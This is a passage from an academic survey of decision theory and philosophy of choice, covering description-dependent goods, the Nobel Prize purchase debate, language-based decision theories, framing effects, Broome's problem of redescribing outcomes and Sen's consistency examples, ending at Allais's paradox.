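Al wants ⟨the car, something to drive⟩ and Bob wants ⟨the car, scrap⟩. The object is the same but the descriptions differ, so Al and Bob want different goods. If Cathy also wants the car for scrap, she and Bob want the same good. Stein defines goods using descriptions rather than each person's desire to allow for this. Bob wants to satisfy Bob's desire and Cathy wants to satisfy Cathy's, so if desires defined goods, even two scrap dealers bidding for one car would want different goods.

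A pair can also list several objects in the object's place. Stein contrasts a guitarist who would be happy with any Gibson SG Special with a collector who will accept only the one that Carlos Santana played at Woodstock. Similarly, the dealer wants ⟨the ring or the insurer's copy, four grams of 18-carat gold⟩, and the widow wants ⟨the ring, the one from her wedding⟩. The insurer can list two objects that anyone can count, and the pairs show that only the widow cares which one she gets.

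### Can anyone buy a Nobel Prize?

Stein contrasts his view with two others by imagining three people who want a Nobel Prize. Sally wants it as recognition of her work in chemistry. Timmy thinks it would make his father proud. Ron wants to melt the medal down for cufflinks.

The political philosopher Michael Sandel argued in 2012 that nobody can buy a Nobel Prize. Even if the committee auctioned one every year, he thought, the bought award would not be the real thing, because the sale would destroy what gives the prize its value. On this view the good is the prize itself, and being an award for achievement is one of its essential properties. Lis-Clarke (2026), in *Money, markets and meaning*, concludes that someone who bribes the committee also fails to buy the prize, and stresses that this is a claim about what is possible. A person who thinks he has bought the honour has made a conceptual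 mistake, whether or not he has also done something wrong.

Bleeding Heart Libertarians' *Are there any (real) goods that you can't simply buy?* (2016) describes a counterexample invented by Jason Brennan and Peter Jaworski. An order of nuns gives a World Ethics Prize each year to the person who most deserves moral praise, but the winner has to donate $100,000 to charity to receive it. This shows that a prize for merit can require payment, but not that money alone can buy one, because an undeserving person wouldn't win even by donating $10 million.

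A harder question for Sandel is what makes a property essential. Lis-Clarke distinguishes essentialists, who hold that a good has its value by nature, whatever anyone thinks, from conventionalists, who hold that it has the value its community takes it to have. "An award for achievement" could be a fixed specification common to everyone if the essentialists are right, but if the conventionalists are right, it is common only within a community and changes when that community's view changes.

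The philosopher David Dick gave a different account in 2017. He calls a good transformable if acquiring it in a certain way changes it so that it no longer satisfies the person who wanted it. The prize is transformable for Sally, because a bought prize wouldn't recognise her work, but it isn't for Ron, because bought gold makes equally good cufflinks. Stein agrees with Dick about who can buy what, but he reads Dick as identifying goods with descriptions. He objects that a description of a medal isn't a medal, and that counting three descriptions hides that three people are competing for one prize.

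| | Sandel | Dick | Stein |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the good is | The prize, with its essential properties | What satisfies a particular person's desire | The prize paired with a description |
| Goods that Sally, Timmy and Ron want | One | Three | Three, involving one object |
| Can Sally buy what she wants? | No | No | No |
| Can Ron? | He can buy a medal, but not a real Nobel Prize | Yes | Yes |

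A similar case arose outside philosophy in January 2026, when the Venezuelan opposition leader María Corina Machado gave her Nobel Peace Prize medal to Donald Trump. The Nobel Institute responded that the honour remains "inseparably linked" to the winner (Ford, 2026, *Title 'inseparably' linked to person, Nobel Institute says*). According to AFP's *The medal is not the prize, says Nobel Committee* (2026), this holds whatever happens to the medal, the diploma and the money.

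This seems to support Stein, since Ron's cufflinks could have changed hands that day and Sally's recognition could not. But if the medal can go to Washington while the title stays with Machado, the medal and the title are two objects, which is a problem for Stein's example. Ron wants the medal and Timmy wants to be listed as a laureate, so they may not want the same object. Counting cars is easy, but to count Nobel Prizes we first have to decide what a Nobel Prize is. Stein hoped to avoid that question by leaving out essential properties.

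### Competition, substitutes and prices

The pair is most useful for working out who competes with whom. Whether two people can share an object depends on the object and on what each wants it for. Al can't drive a car that Bob is stripping. But Stein points out that if someone put the Nobel Prize up for sale, Timmy and Ron could buy it together, provided Timmy cared only about the listing and left the medal to Ron. If the price were $50,000, and Timmy would pay at most $45,000 and Ron at most $10,000, neither would buy it alone, but together they would pay up to $55,000.

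Descriptions also determine what counts as a substitute. If two other awards would make Timmy's father just as proud, Timmy should buy whichever of the three is cheapest. Sally has no reason to treat them as interchangeable, even though she and Timmy both say they want the Nobel.

Stein uses the same idea to explain how Al might outbid Bob. Suppose Al's favourite car, which works, is on sale for $500, and a wreck is on sale for $550. Bob can sell the metal in either for $700, so he prefers the working car, which would make him $200 rather than $150. If Al offers $560 for it, Bob would make only $140 by matching the offer, so he buys the wreck instead. Without the wreck, Bob would have kept bidding until the price reached $700. Al therefore pays about $140 less because the wreck is for sale, although he would never consider buying it.

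Cathy's arrival removes this saving. If she can also get $700 for the metal in either vehicle, two scrap dealers are competing for one wreck. The one who doesn't get it will bid up to $700 for the working car, so Al has to pay slightly more than that. To predict the price, we have to know how many objects there are and how many bidders want them under each description.

Lancaster's table would give the same answer here. It could have one row for the weight of metal and another for whether the car runs, and Bob and Cathy would place no value on the second. The pair is more useful than the table when the description concerns how a particular person gets the object. A row for "won by its owner on merit" would have the same problem as the row for "comes from the buyer's own marriage", because the medal's score would depend on who has it and how she got it.

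### Whose description, and what if it is false?

To use the pair, somebody has to supply the description. Stein allows any number of descriptions as long as they are part of what people desire, but this doesn't settle how detailed they should be. Bob may want the car for its copper and Cathy for its catalytic converter. If we describe the car as scrap, they want the same good, but if we name the parts, they want different goods and could split the car between them. Al may want the car as something to drive, something to drive to work, and something better than his brother's car. Formal theories of description-dependent choice have to specify which of these descriptions counts.

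Courts and regulators sometimes have to decide which description of a good fits the way its buyer sees it. Under American law, the Howey test helps determine whether a purchase is an investment contract, partly by considering whether the buyer expects a profit. Stein cites disputes over cryptocurrency startups, where regulators have to decide whether people bought digital coins to use them or to speculate on their price. Regulators can do this without relying on what the buyers say, so a description can be at least partly checked. But they are choosing between two broad descriptions already set out in law. An economist who had to infer Al's description from his bids alone would have much less evidence.

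Stein accepts that a person can want ⟨x, φ⟩ when the description φ is false of x, but he leaves open whether such a good exists. If nothing would make Timmy's father proud, Stein calls the prize under that description an impossible good. The explorer Ponce de León could also want the Fountain of Youth even though there was no fountain. Stein suggests that we might write such goods in the usual way and call them impossible, or leave the object's place empty, but he doesn't choose between these options.

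For snake oil, the choice affects the list of goods. The list needs an entry for ⟨the bottle, a cure⟩, although nothing in the shop matches it, just as Lancaster's table needed the believed cure to predict any sales. The buyer takes home ⟨the bottle, coloured water⟩, which he wouldn't have paid anything for.

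## Building outcomes from the agent's own descriptions

Stein's pairs work only if somebody supplies the right descriptions. Some decision theorists try to recover them from what people choose. An observer asks a person to choose between options described in ordinary sentences, then works out a set of outcomes, probabilities and utilities that fits her choices.

### Savage's ready-made outcomes

In Savage's theory, an act assigns an outcome to each state, and the theory takes the lists of states and outcomes as given. An observer must therefore decide whether to list the widow's own ring and a stranger's as one outcome or two before he asks her anything. That decision already assumes an answer to whether the rings are the same good, which is the question in dispute.

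Blume, Easley and Halpern (2018), in *Constructive Decision Theory*, object that real choices come without such lists. People choose between "buy 100 shares of IBM" and "leave the money in the bank". Savage defined a state as a description of the world "leaving no relevant aspect undescribed", but somebody has to decide which aspects are relevant. On their reading, Savage thought that the decision maker constructs the states, and later theorists came to treat the states as part of the problem.

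When an experimenter poses a choice in words, he tests whether the subject's answers are consistent with the theory, given how he pictures the states and outcomes. If her answers violate the theory, she may be inconsistent, or she may have pictured different outcomes.

### Choices as short programs

Blume and colleagues replace Savage's acts with simple computer programs. They build these programs from a few basic choices, such as "keep the ring" and "take $400", and a few tests, which are yes-or-no questions about the world. If a and b are programs and t is a test, then "if t then a else b" is also a program. The widow, who suspects the jeweller switched her ring, can consider "if the ring is mine then keep it, else take $400". An observer can offer her this program without deciding what its outcomes are.

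Tests are sentences, and two sentences that an observer considers equivalent may not be equivalent for the person choosing. A shopper who doesn't know that 18-carat gold is three-quarters gold may accept the program "if the ring is 18-carat then buy it, else don't" and refuse "if the ring is three-quarters gold then buy it, else don't". Blume and colleagues give each person a "theory", a set of statements that she takes to be true whatever happens. If the shopper's theory includes the equivalence, she must be indifferent between the two programs. Otherwise, she can rank them as she likes.

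Their main axiom is called cancellation. Take two lists of programs, a₁ to aₙ and b₁ to bₙ, and suppose that, however the tests turn out, both lists lead to the same basic choices, counting repeats. If the person likes each of a₁ to aₙ₋₁ at least as much as its partner on the other list, then she must like bₙ at least as much as aₙ. For example:

| | If the ring is hers | If it isn't |
|---|---|---|
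| a₁ | Keep it | Get nothing |
| b₁ | Take $400 | Get nothing |
| a₂ | Take $400 | Get a necklace |
| b₂ | Keep it | Get a necklace |

Each list contains one "keep it" and one "take $400" if the ring is hers, and one "nothing" and one "necklace" if it isn't. Cancellation therefore requires that if the widow likes a₁ at least as much as b₁, she likes b₂ at least as much as a₂, so what she would get if the ring weren't hers can't affect whether she would rather keep it or take $400 if it is. Cancellation also implies that her preferences are transitive.

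### From preferences to outcomes

Blume and colleagues prove that a person's preferences over programs satisfy a version of cancellation if and only if there are states, outcomes, probabilities and utilities for which she ranks programs by expected utility. If she can compare every pair of programs, one probability distribution and one utility function are enough. If she can't, the theorem uses a set of distributions or a set of utility functions, and she likes one program at least as much as another only when its expected utility is at least as high for every member of the set. A second theorem extends the result to programs that include lotteries, with an added continuity condition.

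The proof first assigns a number to each basic choice in each situation, so that adding up the numbers reproduces the person's ranking of programs. Each pair of a situation and a choice then counts as a separate outcome. The utility of an outcome is its number divided by the probability of its situation, and the probabilities can be any that are above zero. Here are two sets of utilities for the widow, from observers who pick different probabilities.

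| Outcome | Number | Utility if the ring is hers with probability 1/2 | Utility if the ring is hers with probability 3/4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| She keeps her own ring | 12 | 24 | 16 |
| She keeps a stranger's ring | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| She takes $400 for her own ring | 3 | 6 | 4 |
| She takes $400 for a stranger's ring | 3 | 6 | 12 |

Both observers calculate an expected utility of 12 for keeping the ring whether or not it is hers, 6 for taking the $400 either way, and 15 for keeping the ring only if it is hers, so they predict the same choices. But one concludes that she thinks the ring is as likely to be hers as not and values the $400 the same in both cases. The other concludes that she is fairly sure the ring is hers and values the $400 three times as much if it isn't. The observers cannot determine which of them is right from her choices among these programs.

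Blume and colleagues acknowledge that talk of beliefs and desires makes sense here only if the chosen outcomes have "some justification external to our theory". The theorem therefore shows only that some set of outcomes would fit the widow's choices, not how she sees the ring.

### When the observer supplies the outcomes

Some decisions have an obvious list of outcomes, such as the sums of money that an insurance policy might pay. Blume and colleagues prove another theorem for these cases, but it assumes more about the person's preferences. The list must have a best and a worst item, and every basic choice must fall between them in every situation that matters to her. She must be able to rank all the listed outcomes and all lotteries over them, and this ranking must not depend on how the tests turn out. Their proof covers only the language with lotteries, and they expect a version without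 lotteries to be hard to obtain.

If the list of outcomes runs from $0 to $10,000, then $400 is a single outcome with a single utility. In the widow's case, $400 contributes 3 to her total in both situations. Since its utility is the same in both, the situations must be equally likely, which rules out the second observer's interpretation.

But her ring isn't on the list, so the theorem has to represent it with outcomes that are. The proof treats "keep the ring" as an act that yields either the best outcome or the worst, depending on some further feature of the state. If she values keeping the ring as much as an even chance of $10,000, the proof represents it as that chance. Blume and colleagues give the example of 100 shares of Google, which they represent as $50,000 if the investment is good and nothing if it is bad. This makes sense for shares, which people buy for the money, but the widow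 doesn't think her ring might turn into $10,000. This approach keeps the outcomes common and checkable, but it moves her view of the ring into an invented uncertainty about the world.

### Instructions that leave something open

Blume and colleagues use sentences for the tests but leave the basic choices unanalysed. In *Language-based Decisions*, Bjorndahl and Halpern (2021) describe the choices in sentences too. Their actions have the form "if ψ then do(φ)", where ψ and φ are statements and do(φ) means making φ true by some means. In their example, a policy-maker compares raising the minimum wage to $15 with doing nothing. The instruction specifies the new wage, but not whether businesses close or employers automate jobs.

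A selection function fills in the rest. Given the current state ω and the statement φ, it picks one state in which φ is true:

sel(ω, φ) = the state closest to ω in which φ is true

The idea comes from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker's account of "if" sentences about things that didn't happen. What counts as closest depends on the person, and Bjorndahl and Halpern infer it from that person's preferences. Suppose the widow's ring is missing and the insurer promises that she will have "a four-gram 18-carat ring", which could mean her own ring or a copy. If she values this promise exactly as much as a promise of the copy, they infer that the copy is at least as close in her mind as her own ring.

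This inference works for the widow because she values the two rings very differently. The dealer would value all three promises equally, so his indifference doesn't show which ring he expects. In such cases the proof breaks the tie arbitrarily.

Besides cancellation and completeness, Bjorndahl and Halpern's theorem requires three axioms. A person must be indifferent between doing nothing and making something true that is already true. Once the situation is fully described, she must treat a vague instruction as equivalent to one of the more precise instructions it could stand for. Closeness must also be transitive. If all these axioms hold, she chooses as if she first made each vague instruction definite and then maximized expected utility.

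Two policy-makers with the same utilities and the same probabilities could then disagree about the minimum wage because one imagines businesses closing as a result and the other doesn't. Bjorndahl and Halpern present this as a direction for future work on several agents. But the example doesn't fit neatly into their three-way division, because whether businesses would close looks like an ordinary factual belief that evidence could correct. The widow, by contrast, is interpreting an ambiguous phrase in the insurer's promise, which economic evidence wouldn't clarify.

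In *Sequential Language-based Decisions*, Bjorndahl and Halpern (2023) extend the framework to plans with several steps, such as phoning a friend and then walking to a café. They concede that cancellation is "not particularly intuitive" and hope to break it into weaker axioms that are easier to judge.

### 600 people at risk

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman devised a well-known problem about a disease expected to kill 600 people. One group of subjects reads that programme A will save 200 people, while programme B has a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Another group reads that 400 people will die under A, while under B there is a one-third chance that nobody will die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 will. Most people choose A in the "saved" wording and B in the "die" wording. No expected utility function can represent someone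 who switches this way if the list of outcomes has a single entry for "200 live and 400 die".

In Blume and colleagues' language, the two wordings are two tests. Given the "saved" test, the person compares "if the 'saved' description is true then choose A, else do nothing" with the same program for B, and likewise for the "die" test. Suppose A's advantage over B contributes the following numbers to her total:

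| Situation | A's advantage over B |
|---|---|
| Both descriptions are true | 0 |
| Only the "saved" description is true | +1 |
| Only the "die" description is true | −1 |

Under the "saved" description, the total is 0 + 1 = 1, so she chooses A. Under the "die" description, the total is 0 − 1 = −1, so she chooses B. She satisfies cancellation and maximizes expected utility. But if her theory includes the fact that the two descriptions are equivalent, only the first row is left, and no single number in that row could make her prefer A under one wording and B under the other.

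In Bjorndahl and Halpern's language, the two wordings of A can describe different options. Suppose everyone living has utility 1 and everyone dying has utility 0, so B is worth 1/3 in either wording. "200 people are saved" doesn't mention the other 400. If an agent imagines a state where their fate is still open, she may give it a utility of 0.5 and choose A. If "400 people die" makes her imagine a state where nobody is rescued, she may give it 0.2 and choose B. Someone who imagines the same state for both sentences must give it one utility, so she can't strictly prefer A in one wording and B in the other.

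For this to work, the modeller has to write "200 are saved" and "400 die" as separate basic statements. If he defines dying as not being saved, the sentences become logically equivalent, and as Bjorndahl and Halpern note, cancellation requires agents to treat logically equivalent sentences alike. Blume and colleagues avoid this problem for tests by allowing agents who don't recognize all logical equivalences, and their theorems still hold for such agents.

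Both versions explain the switch by what the person would want in situations that the observer considers impossible, where 200 of the 600 are saved and yet it is false that 400 die. This explanation is reasonable for someone who hasn't done the subtraction, but less convincing for experts. Blume and colleagues discuss a study of lung cancer treatments in which 18% of participants preferred radiation to surgery when they read survival rates, and 44% did when they read the equivalent death rates. Capraro, Halpern and Perc (2022), in *From outcome-based to language-based preferences*, note that this kind of difference appears even among experienced physicians, who surely know that if 90 of 100 patients live, 10 die. Perhaps they don't use this knowledge when they choose, but then their "theory" in the formal sense isn't a list of what they believe.

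Blume and colleagues suggest measuring the size of a framing effect by the probability a person gives to situations where only one of two equivalent descriptions is true. Their own proof undermines this measure when the outcomes are subjective, because it shows that an observer can pick any probabilities above zero and adjust the utilities to match. The observer could then report a framing effect of 1% or 99% from the same choices.

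### What monetary outcomes can't explain

Capraro and colleagues review experiments on anonymous, one-off games for money and list seven regularities in how people play. Utility functions that depend only on how much money each player gets can explain three of them: people share money they could keep, refuse small offers even when this leaves them with nothing, and cooperate when cheating would pay more. Someone who cares about other players' payoffs, or dislikes inequality, might do all of these.

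The remaining four regularities don't fit any utility function of this kind:

- Many people tell the truth when a lie would earn them more, and they choose differently between the same sums of money when no lie is involved.
- Adding an option to take money makes people less generous. In one experiment a "dictator" with $10 could give up to $5 to someone who had $5, and about 70% gave something. When dictators could also take $1, the most common choice was to give nothing, although only 20% took the dollar.
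- Some people share when they have to play, but avoid the game if they can, and a few even pay $1 to do so.
- The wording of the instructions changes what people do. More people turn down a low offer when the experimenter calls this "rejecting the proposer's offer" than when he calls it "reducing the proposer's payoff".

"Outcome-based" here refers only to the players and their monetary payoffs. An observer can check whether a message was false, whether the rules allowed taking and whether players could leave the game, and so could add these facts to the outcomes without asking players how they see the game, much as Lancaster's defenders add rows to the table. Capraro and colleagues report several models that do something similar by adding a term for how socially appropriate or morally right an action is.

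The effect of wording is better evidence that descriptions matter in themselves, because the options stay the same, but the effect is inconsistent. Some experimenters found that dictators are more generous when the instructions describe the choice as taking rather than giving, but others failed to replicate this. When wording does affect choices, it may do so by changing people's beliefs. More people cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma called "the community game" than in one called "the Wall Street game". One model that Capraro and colleagues discuss explains such differences by supposing that the name changes how altruistic players expect their opponents to be.

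Capraro and colleagues propose defining utility directly on the agent's descriptions, which can be coarser than the observer's. A shopper may drive five kilometres to save $50 on a $300 purchase but not on a $20,000 one. If she thinks of both $19,950 and $20,000 as "around $20,000", they have the same utility for her, although she knows they differ. An observer who lists every price separately can reproduce this by assigning the two prices the same utility, but he still has to study the shopper to find out which prices she counts as "around $20,000".

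### Old choices and new descriptions

Dekel and Lipman (2010), in *How Not to Do Decision Theory*, argue that a theory of how people actually choose should provide predictions and understanding. Constructed outcomes allow some predictions. If the widow would rather keep her own ring than take $400 when the alternative is nothing, cancellation predicts that she will still prefer to keep it when the alternative is a necklace. If she doesn't, the theory is wrong about her. Blume and colleagues can therefore answer the charge that a theory of description-dependent choice permits any preference. An observer can run this test without assuming anything about how she pictures the outcomes.

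With three basic choices and ten tests, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible situations and 3,072 outcomes, and one more test doubles both. The method cannot predict how someone will respond to a new description. Suppose the insurer stops offering the widow "an exact copy" and offers "a replica by the original jeweller". Her earlier choices determine a utility for the copy, but no axiom extends it to the replica. Lancaster's table could predict Ann's response to a food she had never seen because a laboratory could measure what was in it. Here the observer needs to know whether the widow regards the two phrases as equivalent, and he may not be able to learn this from her choices, since she could be indifferent between two things that she sees as quite different.

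Le Menestrel and Van Wassenhove (2001), in *The Domain and Interpretation of Utility Functions*, raise a related worry about treating one object as several, depending on the situation in which it appears. If an orange offered beside a pear is a different object from an orange offered beside an apple, it is difficult to predict choices in one situation from choices in another. They propose keeping the objects and their utilities the same across situations and letting the way a person handles the objects vary. They compare this to a pair of scales with arms of unequal length, on which the lighter object can pull its side down.

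In one study, most people chose cleaner air in their town over adding a video recorder to their television, yet put a higher price on the recorder. Le Menestrel and Van Wassenhove assign the recorder the higher utility and say that the direct comparison is biased towards clean air. The observer then doesn't have to list "clean air when compared with a recorder" as a separate good. But he can establish only the direction of the bias, not its size, because utility has no natural zero to measure from. And if the bias can differ in every new comparison, he can predict choices no better than before.

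People can trade without sharing a list of outcomes. Blume and colleagues imagine one trader who judges Google by its price-earnings ratio and another who consults astrological tables. Neither understands the other's reasons, but they can trade because both recognize the offer "buy 100 shares of Google". The widow and the dealer can also agree on a sale, since "the ring for $400" means the same transfer to both. An observer could construct a utility function for each of them from such offers, but each function would have its own set of outcomes, and the theorems don't establish which of the widow's outcomes corresponds to which of the dealer's.

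## Whether redescribing outcomes makes the axioms trivial

An observer who lists "$400 for her own ring" and "$400 for a stranger's ring" as separate outcomes can make sense of choices that would look inconsistent if he listed $400 once. But if he may split outcomes whenever the person sees a difference, it is unclear whether any choices would still count as inconsistent. John Broome raised this problem in *Weighing Goods* (1991) with the example of a man called Maurice.

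### Home, Rome and the mountains

Maurice is deciding how to spend a holiday. Between Rome and mountaineering he chooses Rome, because mountaineering frightens him. Between home and Rome he chooses home, because sightseeing bores him. But between home and mountaineering he chooses mountaineering, because he thinks it would be cowardly to stay at home when he could climb. Turning down the mountains for Rome strikes him as cultured, so cowardice doesn't come into it. Writing ≻ for "is preferred to", we get a cycle:

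home ≻ Rome ≻ mountaineering ≻ home

This violates transitivity, so Maurice has no utility function over the three holidays. The number for home would have to be greater than itself.

His reasons are sensible, though, and he can defend himself by splitting "home" in two. Staying at home after turning down Rome isn't cowardly, and staying at home after turning down the mountains is. With four outcomes, the cycle disappears:

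home without cowardice ≻ Rome ≻ mountaineering ≻ home with cowardice

The numbers 4, 3, 2 and 1 now represent his preferences.

But anyone can redescribe outcomes this way. Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, imagines an investor, Herb, who prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat. Herb simply hates the idea of buying Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen. If he lists "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" and "Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen" as separate outcomes, his preferences are transitive, like Maurice's.

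If each holiday counts as a single outcome, transitivity is a demanding condition. Ten holidays make 45 pairs, so there are 2⁴⁵, or about 35 trillion, ways of choosing one from each pair. Only 3.6 million of them are transitive. But suppose we label each holiday with the alternative it was compared with. "Rome when the alternative is home" then appears in only one comparison, and so does every other outcome. Transitivity applies only when two comparisons share an outcome, so it no longer excludes any of the 35 trillion. *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?* (Baccelli and Mongin, 2021) quotes a similar warning from the psychologist Amos Tversky, who wrote in 1975 that without constraints on how we interpret outcomes, the theory "becomes empty from both descriptive and normative standpoints".

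### Broome's remedy

Broome aimed the argument at followers of David Hume. His *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993) describes a Humean as someone who believes that no preference is irrational on its own, even preferring the destruction of the world to a scratched finger. Moderate Humeans add that some combinations of preferences are irrational, and cycles are their standard example. If Maurice and Herb can avoid any cycle by splitting one outcome into several, moderate Humeans have no combination left to call irrational. Broome concludes that the moderate Humean "must either become extreme or cease to be a Humean" (quoted in Mamou 2018, *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*).

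His own solution is to count two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. He calls such a difference a justifier. Alternatively, we could let people distinguish outcomes however they like but require them to be indifferent between any two that don't differ by a justifier.

The two versions have the same effect. Suppose cowardice were not a justifier. On the first version there is only one outcome called "home", and Maurice's preferences are still cyclical. On the second he may distinguish two such outcomes, but he must be indifferent between them. Since he prefers home without cowardice to Rome, and Rome to mountaineering, he would then have to prefer home with cowardice to mountaineering, which he doesn't.

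This remedy depends on a standard of value that doesn't come from Maurice's preferences. His preferences are defensible only if staying at home really would be cowardly and worse for that reason. His caring about this isn't enough, because Herb cares about his pairings too. Filipović explains that, for Broome, a fact can be a justifier if it changes how good the outcome is. What is good for someone can differ from what they prefer. In *Ethics out of Economics*, Broome (1999) says that he prefers brushing his teeth thoroughly to giving them a quick swish, but his dentist has hinted that thorough brushing wears them out. If the dentist is right, Broome prefers what is worse for him. A Humean can accept that Broome has a false belief about his teeth, but not that Herb must be indifferent between Fiat in one pairing and Fiat in another, since that would make a preference irrational in itself.

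With Broome's rule, a tour operator could list Maurice's outcomes before Maurice chose anything, and the same list would serve every customer. But he would first need a theory of value that settles some awkward cases. In Filipović's version of the story, Maurice will watch a documentary about mountains if he stays at home, and would feel silly doing so after refusing to climb one. If feeling silly is a justifier, it is hard to see why Herb's hatred isn't. If it isn't one, Maurice may wonder why he should give up a holiday he values more. To decide, the operator has to know whether feeling silly makes staying at home worse, which is close to asking whether Maurice may rationally treat staying at home and feeling silly as a different outcome.

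### Taking the list as given

Mamou replies that Broome expects something from decision theory that it was never meant to provide. When a textbook describes bets on the colour of a ball drawn from an urn, it assumes that the bettor cares only about the money. If she also enjoyed the sight of a red ball, the description of the outcomes should have included it. Every description of a decision problem is assumed to include everything the person cares about, and the axioms apply only after that assumption is made.

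Maurice is therefore irrational if the list of three holidays contains everything that matters to him, but not if the list of four does. Decision theory can't determine which list is right. Mamou wants a separate theory of representation to do this, and argues that if we used one theory to assess both the description and the decision, we could never tell a bad decision from a bad description.

Richard Jeffrey's version of decision theory allows "home" and its two finer versions on the same list, but this does not avoid the problem. The value of "home" is then the average of the two versions' values, weighted by how likely each version is. If Maurice thinks them equally likely, the numbers above give home a value of (4 + 1)/2 = 2.5, below Rome at 3 and above mountaineering at 2. He would then choose Rome over home and home over mountaineering, the opposite of what he does in both cases. When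 someone offers him mountaineering, he knows which version of home he would get. As Mamou points out, he still has to decide which description fits the choice in front of him.

This defence works if somebody fixes the list in advance. The tour operator could ask Maurice on Monday whether it matters to him what he turns down, write the list accordingly, and see on Tuesday whether his choices are transitive. But Herb would say on Monday that the pairings matter to him very much, and the theory that might overrule him doesn't exist yet. Filipović objects that Herb's interests determine both what goes on his list and how he ranks it, so he will rarely fail the test.

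### Preferences nobody can act on

Dreier (1996), in *Rational Preference*, looks for a test that relies on the agent's own standard. Maurice's four-outcome ranking implies that he prefers home without cowardice to mountaineering. Nobody can offer him that choice, because staying at home is cowardly once mountaineering is on offer, but he can imagine it. If he would rather stay at home so long as it weren't cowardly, his preferences are transitive. If he would climb anyway, or had never noticed the cycle and doesn't care what he turned down, they aren't. Transitivity therefore still forbids something, although part of what it forbids is a pattern of hypothetical preferences.

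This also deals with a weakness in Broome's rule, under which cowardice could justify Maurice's choices even if he had never thought of it. Baccelli and Mongin agree with Dreier that we should assess the reasons a person actually has, but they doubt that questioning him will always reveal those reasons.

Mamou gives a counterexample, Mauricette, who makes the same three choices for other reasons. She loves skiing, so she prefers the mountains to home. She loves Rome even more, but going there when she could have stayed at home makes her homesick, so between those two she stays at home. Nothing suggests that she would prefer home to skiing under any description, so she fails the test that Maurice passes, but she seems just as reasonable. The obvious repair is to split "Rome" for her and ask whether she would prefer Rome without homesickness to home. But to know which outcome to split, we must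 already know her reasons or test every combination. With ten holidays, each labelled with its alternative, there are 90 outcomes and 4,005 pairs. The tour operator could really offer only 45 of those pairs, so he would have to take the customer's word for the other 3,960.

Herb might also pass the test. Filipović supposes that he prefers Fiat-beside-Renault to Volkswagen, as the test requires, and objects that his choices are just as circular. But the example is weaker than it looks. Filipović also stipulates that Herb's only objective is a higher return, and the return on a Fiat share doesn't depend on what else the broker offered. If that is his only objective, he breaks the rule, which moderate Humeans already accept, that people should prefer the means to the results they prefer. If he also wants to avoid a feeling he hates, he is eccentric but less clearly irrational.

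Philip Pettit proposed in 1991 that people care about the properties of outcomes. In Mamou's example, John wants to go to a film, but going would disappoint his mother, so going has one property he wants and one he doesn't. On this view, two outcomes differ if they differ in a property that the person desires or dislikes. Pettit concluded that decision theory can't be self-sufficient, because it has to take the list of properties from our ordinary understanding of people. Baccelli and Mongin doubt that this differs much from Dreier's approach, since the properties are just the reasons behind the preferences.

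It does make a difference to the tour operator, because properties carry over to new holidays. If Maurice dislikes cowardice, he should also choose a parachute jump over staying at home. The property "offered beside Volkswagen" carries over to very few other choices. Banning properties of that kind wouldn't exclude every silly reason. Filipović shows this with a version of Herb who, because of the Second World War, values Italian shares less when they are offered beside German ones. But we can at least predict that this Herb would also value Ferrari less beside BMW. The operator has to find out beforehand which properties each customer cares about.

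### Cake, tea and the best chair

In *Internal Consistency of Choice*, the economist Amartya Sen (1993) uses examples like these to argue instead that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the person's objectives, values or norms.

In one of his examples, a guest takes the medium slice of cake when offered a small, a medium and a large one, but takes the small slice when offered only the small and the medium. Her choices violate the contraction property, a condition even more basic than transitivity. Under this condition, someone who chooses an item from a set should also choose it from any subset that contains it. She explains that it's rude to take the largest slice.

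If we redescribe each slice by what it leaves for others, the second plate doesn't contain "the medium slice, leaving the small and the large." The contraction property then never applies, so she can't violate it, which is the emptiness problem again.

A simpler redescription ranks the slices by size. She chooses "next-to-largest" from {smallest, next-to-largest, largest}, and again from {next-to-largest, largest}. The second set is contained in the first, so the axiom applies and she satisfies it, though Baccelli and Mongin treat this as another case where it holds only because it doesn't apply. She would violate it if she took the largest slice from the second plate. This description splits the medium slice, which is next-to-largest on one plate and largest on the other, but the axiom can be violated because the description also merges two slices of different sizes into one outcome. A host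 could measure the slices and list the outcomes before any guest arrived. He would still need the kind of outside information Sen had in mind, namely that his guests follow this rule, because a guest who counts calories needs a list by weight.

In another of Sen's cases, someone accepts an acquaintance's invitation to tea, but stays at home when the acquaintance offers a choice of tea or cocaine. She has learned something about the house from the offer. An observer can list "tea where there is cocaine" and "tea where there isn't" as separate outcomes, and explain her different choice by an ordinary change of belief.

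Sen (1997), in *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, argues that people's preferences may also depend on how a choice is made, including who makes it. A guest at a garden party would be delighted if the host put him in the most comfortable chair, but he won't rush to take it himself. Sen recommends "comprehensive" outcomes, which include the act of choice as well as where everyone ends up sitting. "Taking the best chair" and "being given the best chair" can both be listed as outcomes beforehand, and any other guest can see which happened.

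Ferrante (2008), in *"Chooser Dependant" Preferences, and Attitudes de se*, describes a case in which a preference depends on a difference that no witness could observe. Sen might be happy for the 1998 winner of the Nobel prize in economics to take the best chair, but uneasy about the thought "I take the best chair". Sen won that prize, so both descriptions are of him taking the same chair. Following the philosopher David Lewis, Ferrante treats what Sen prefers as a property that he ascribes to himself. "I take the best chair" can then appear in the same words on everyone's list of alternatives, but refer to a different event for each person. Ferrante also warns that redefining the alternatives after preferences have violated an axiom begs the question, and that we should commit beforehand to what kind of thing preferences are about.

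### Following regret through every outcome

The French economist Allais published a well-known counterexample to expected utility theory in 1953. In it, an urn holds 100 numbered balls, and the prizes are in millions of francs.

| | Balls 1–10 | Ball 11 | Balls 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| B | 500 | 0 | 100 |
| C | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| D | 500 | 0 | 0 |

Allais thought it reasonable to prefer A to B, because A is certain, and also to prefer D to C. But A and B pay the same on balls 12–100, and so do C and D. Without that column, the choice between A and B is identical to the choice between C and D, so Savage's sure-thing principle implies that anyone who prefers A to B should prefer C to D.

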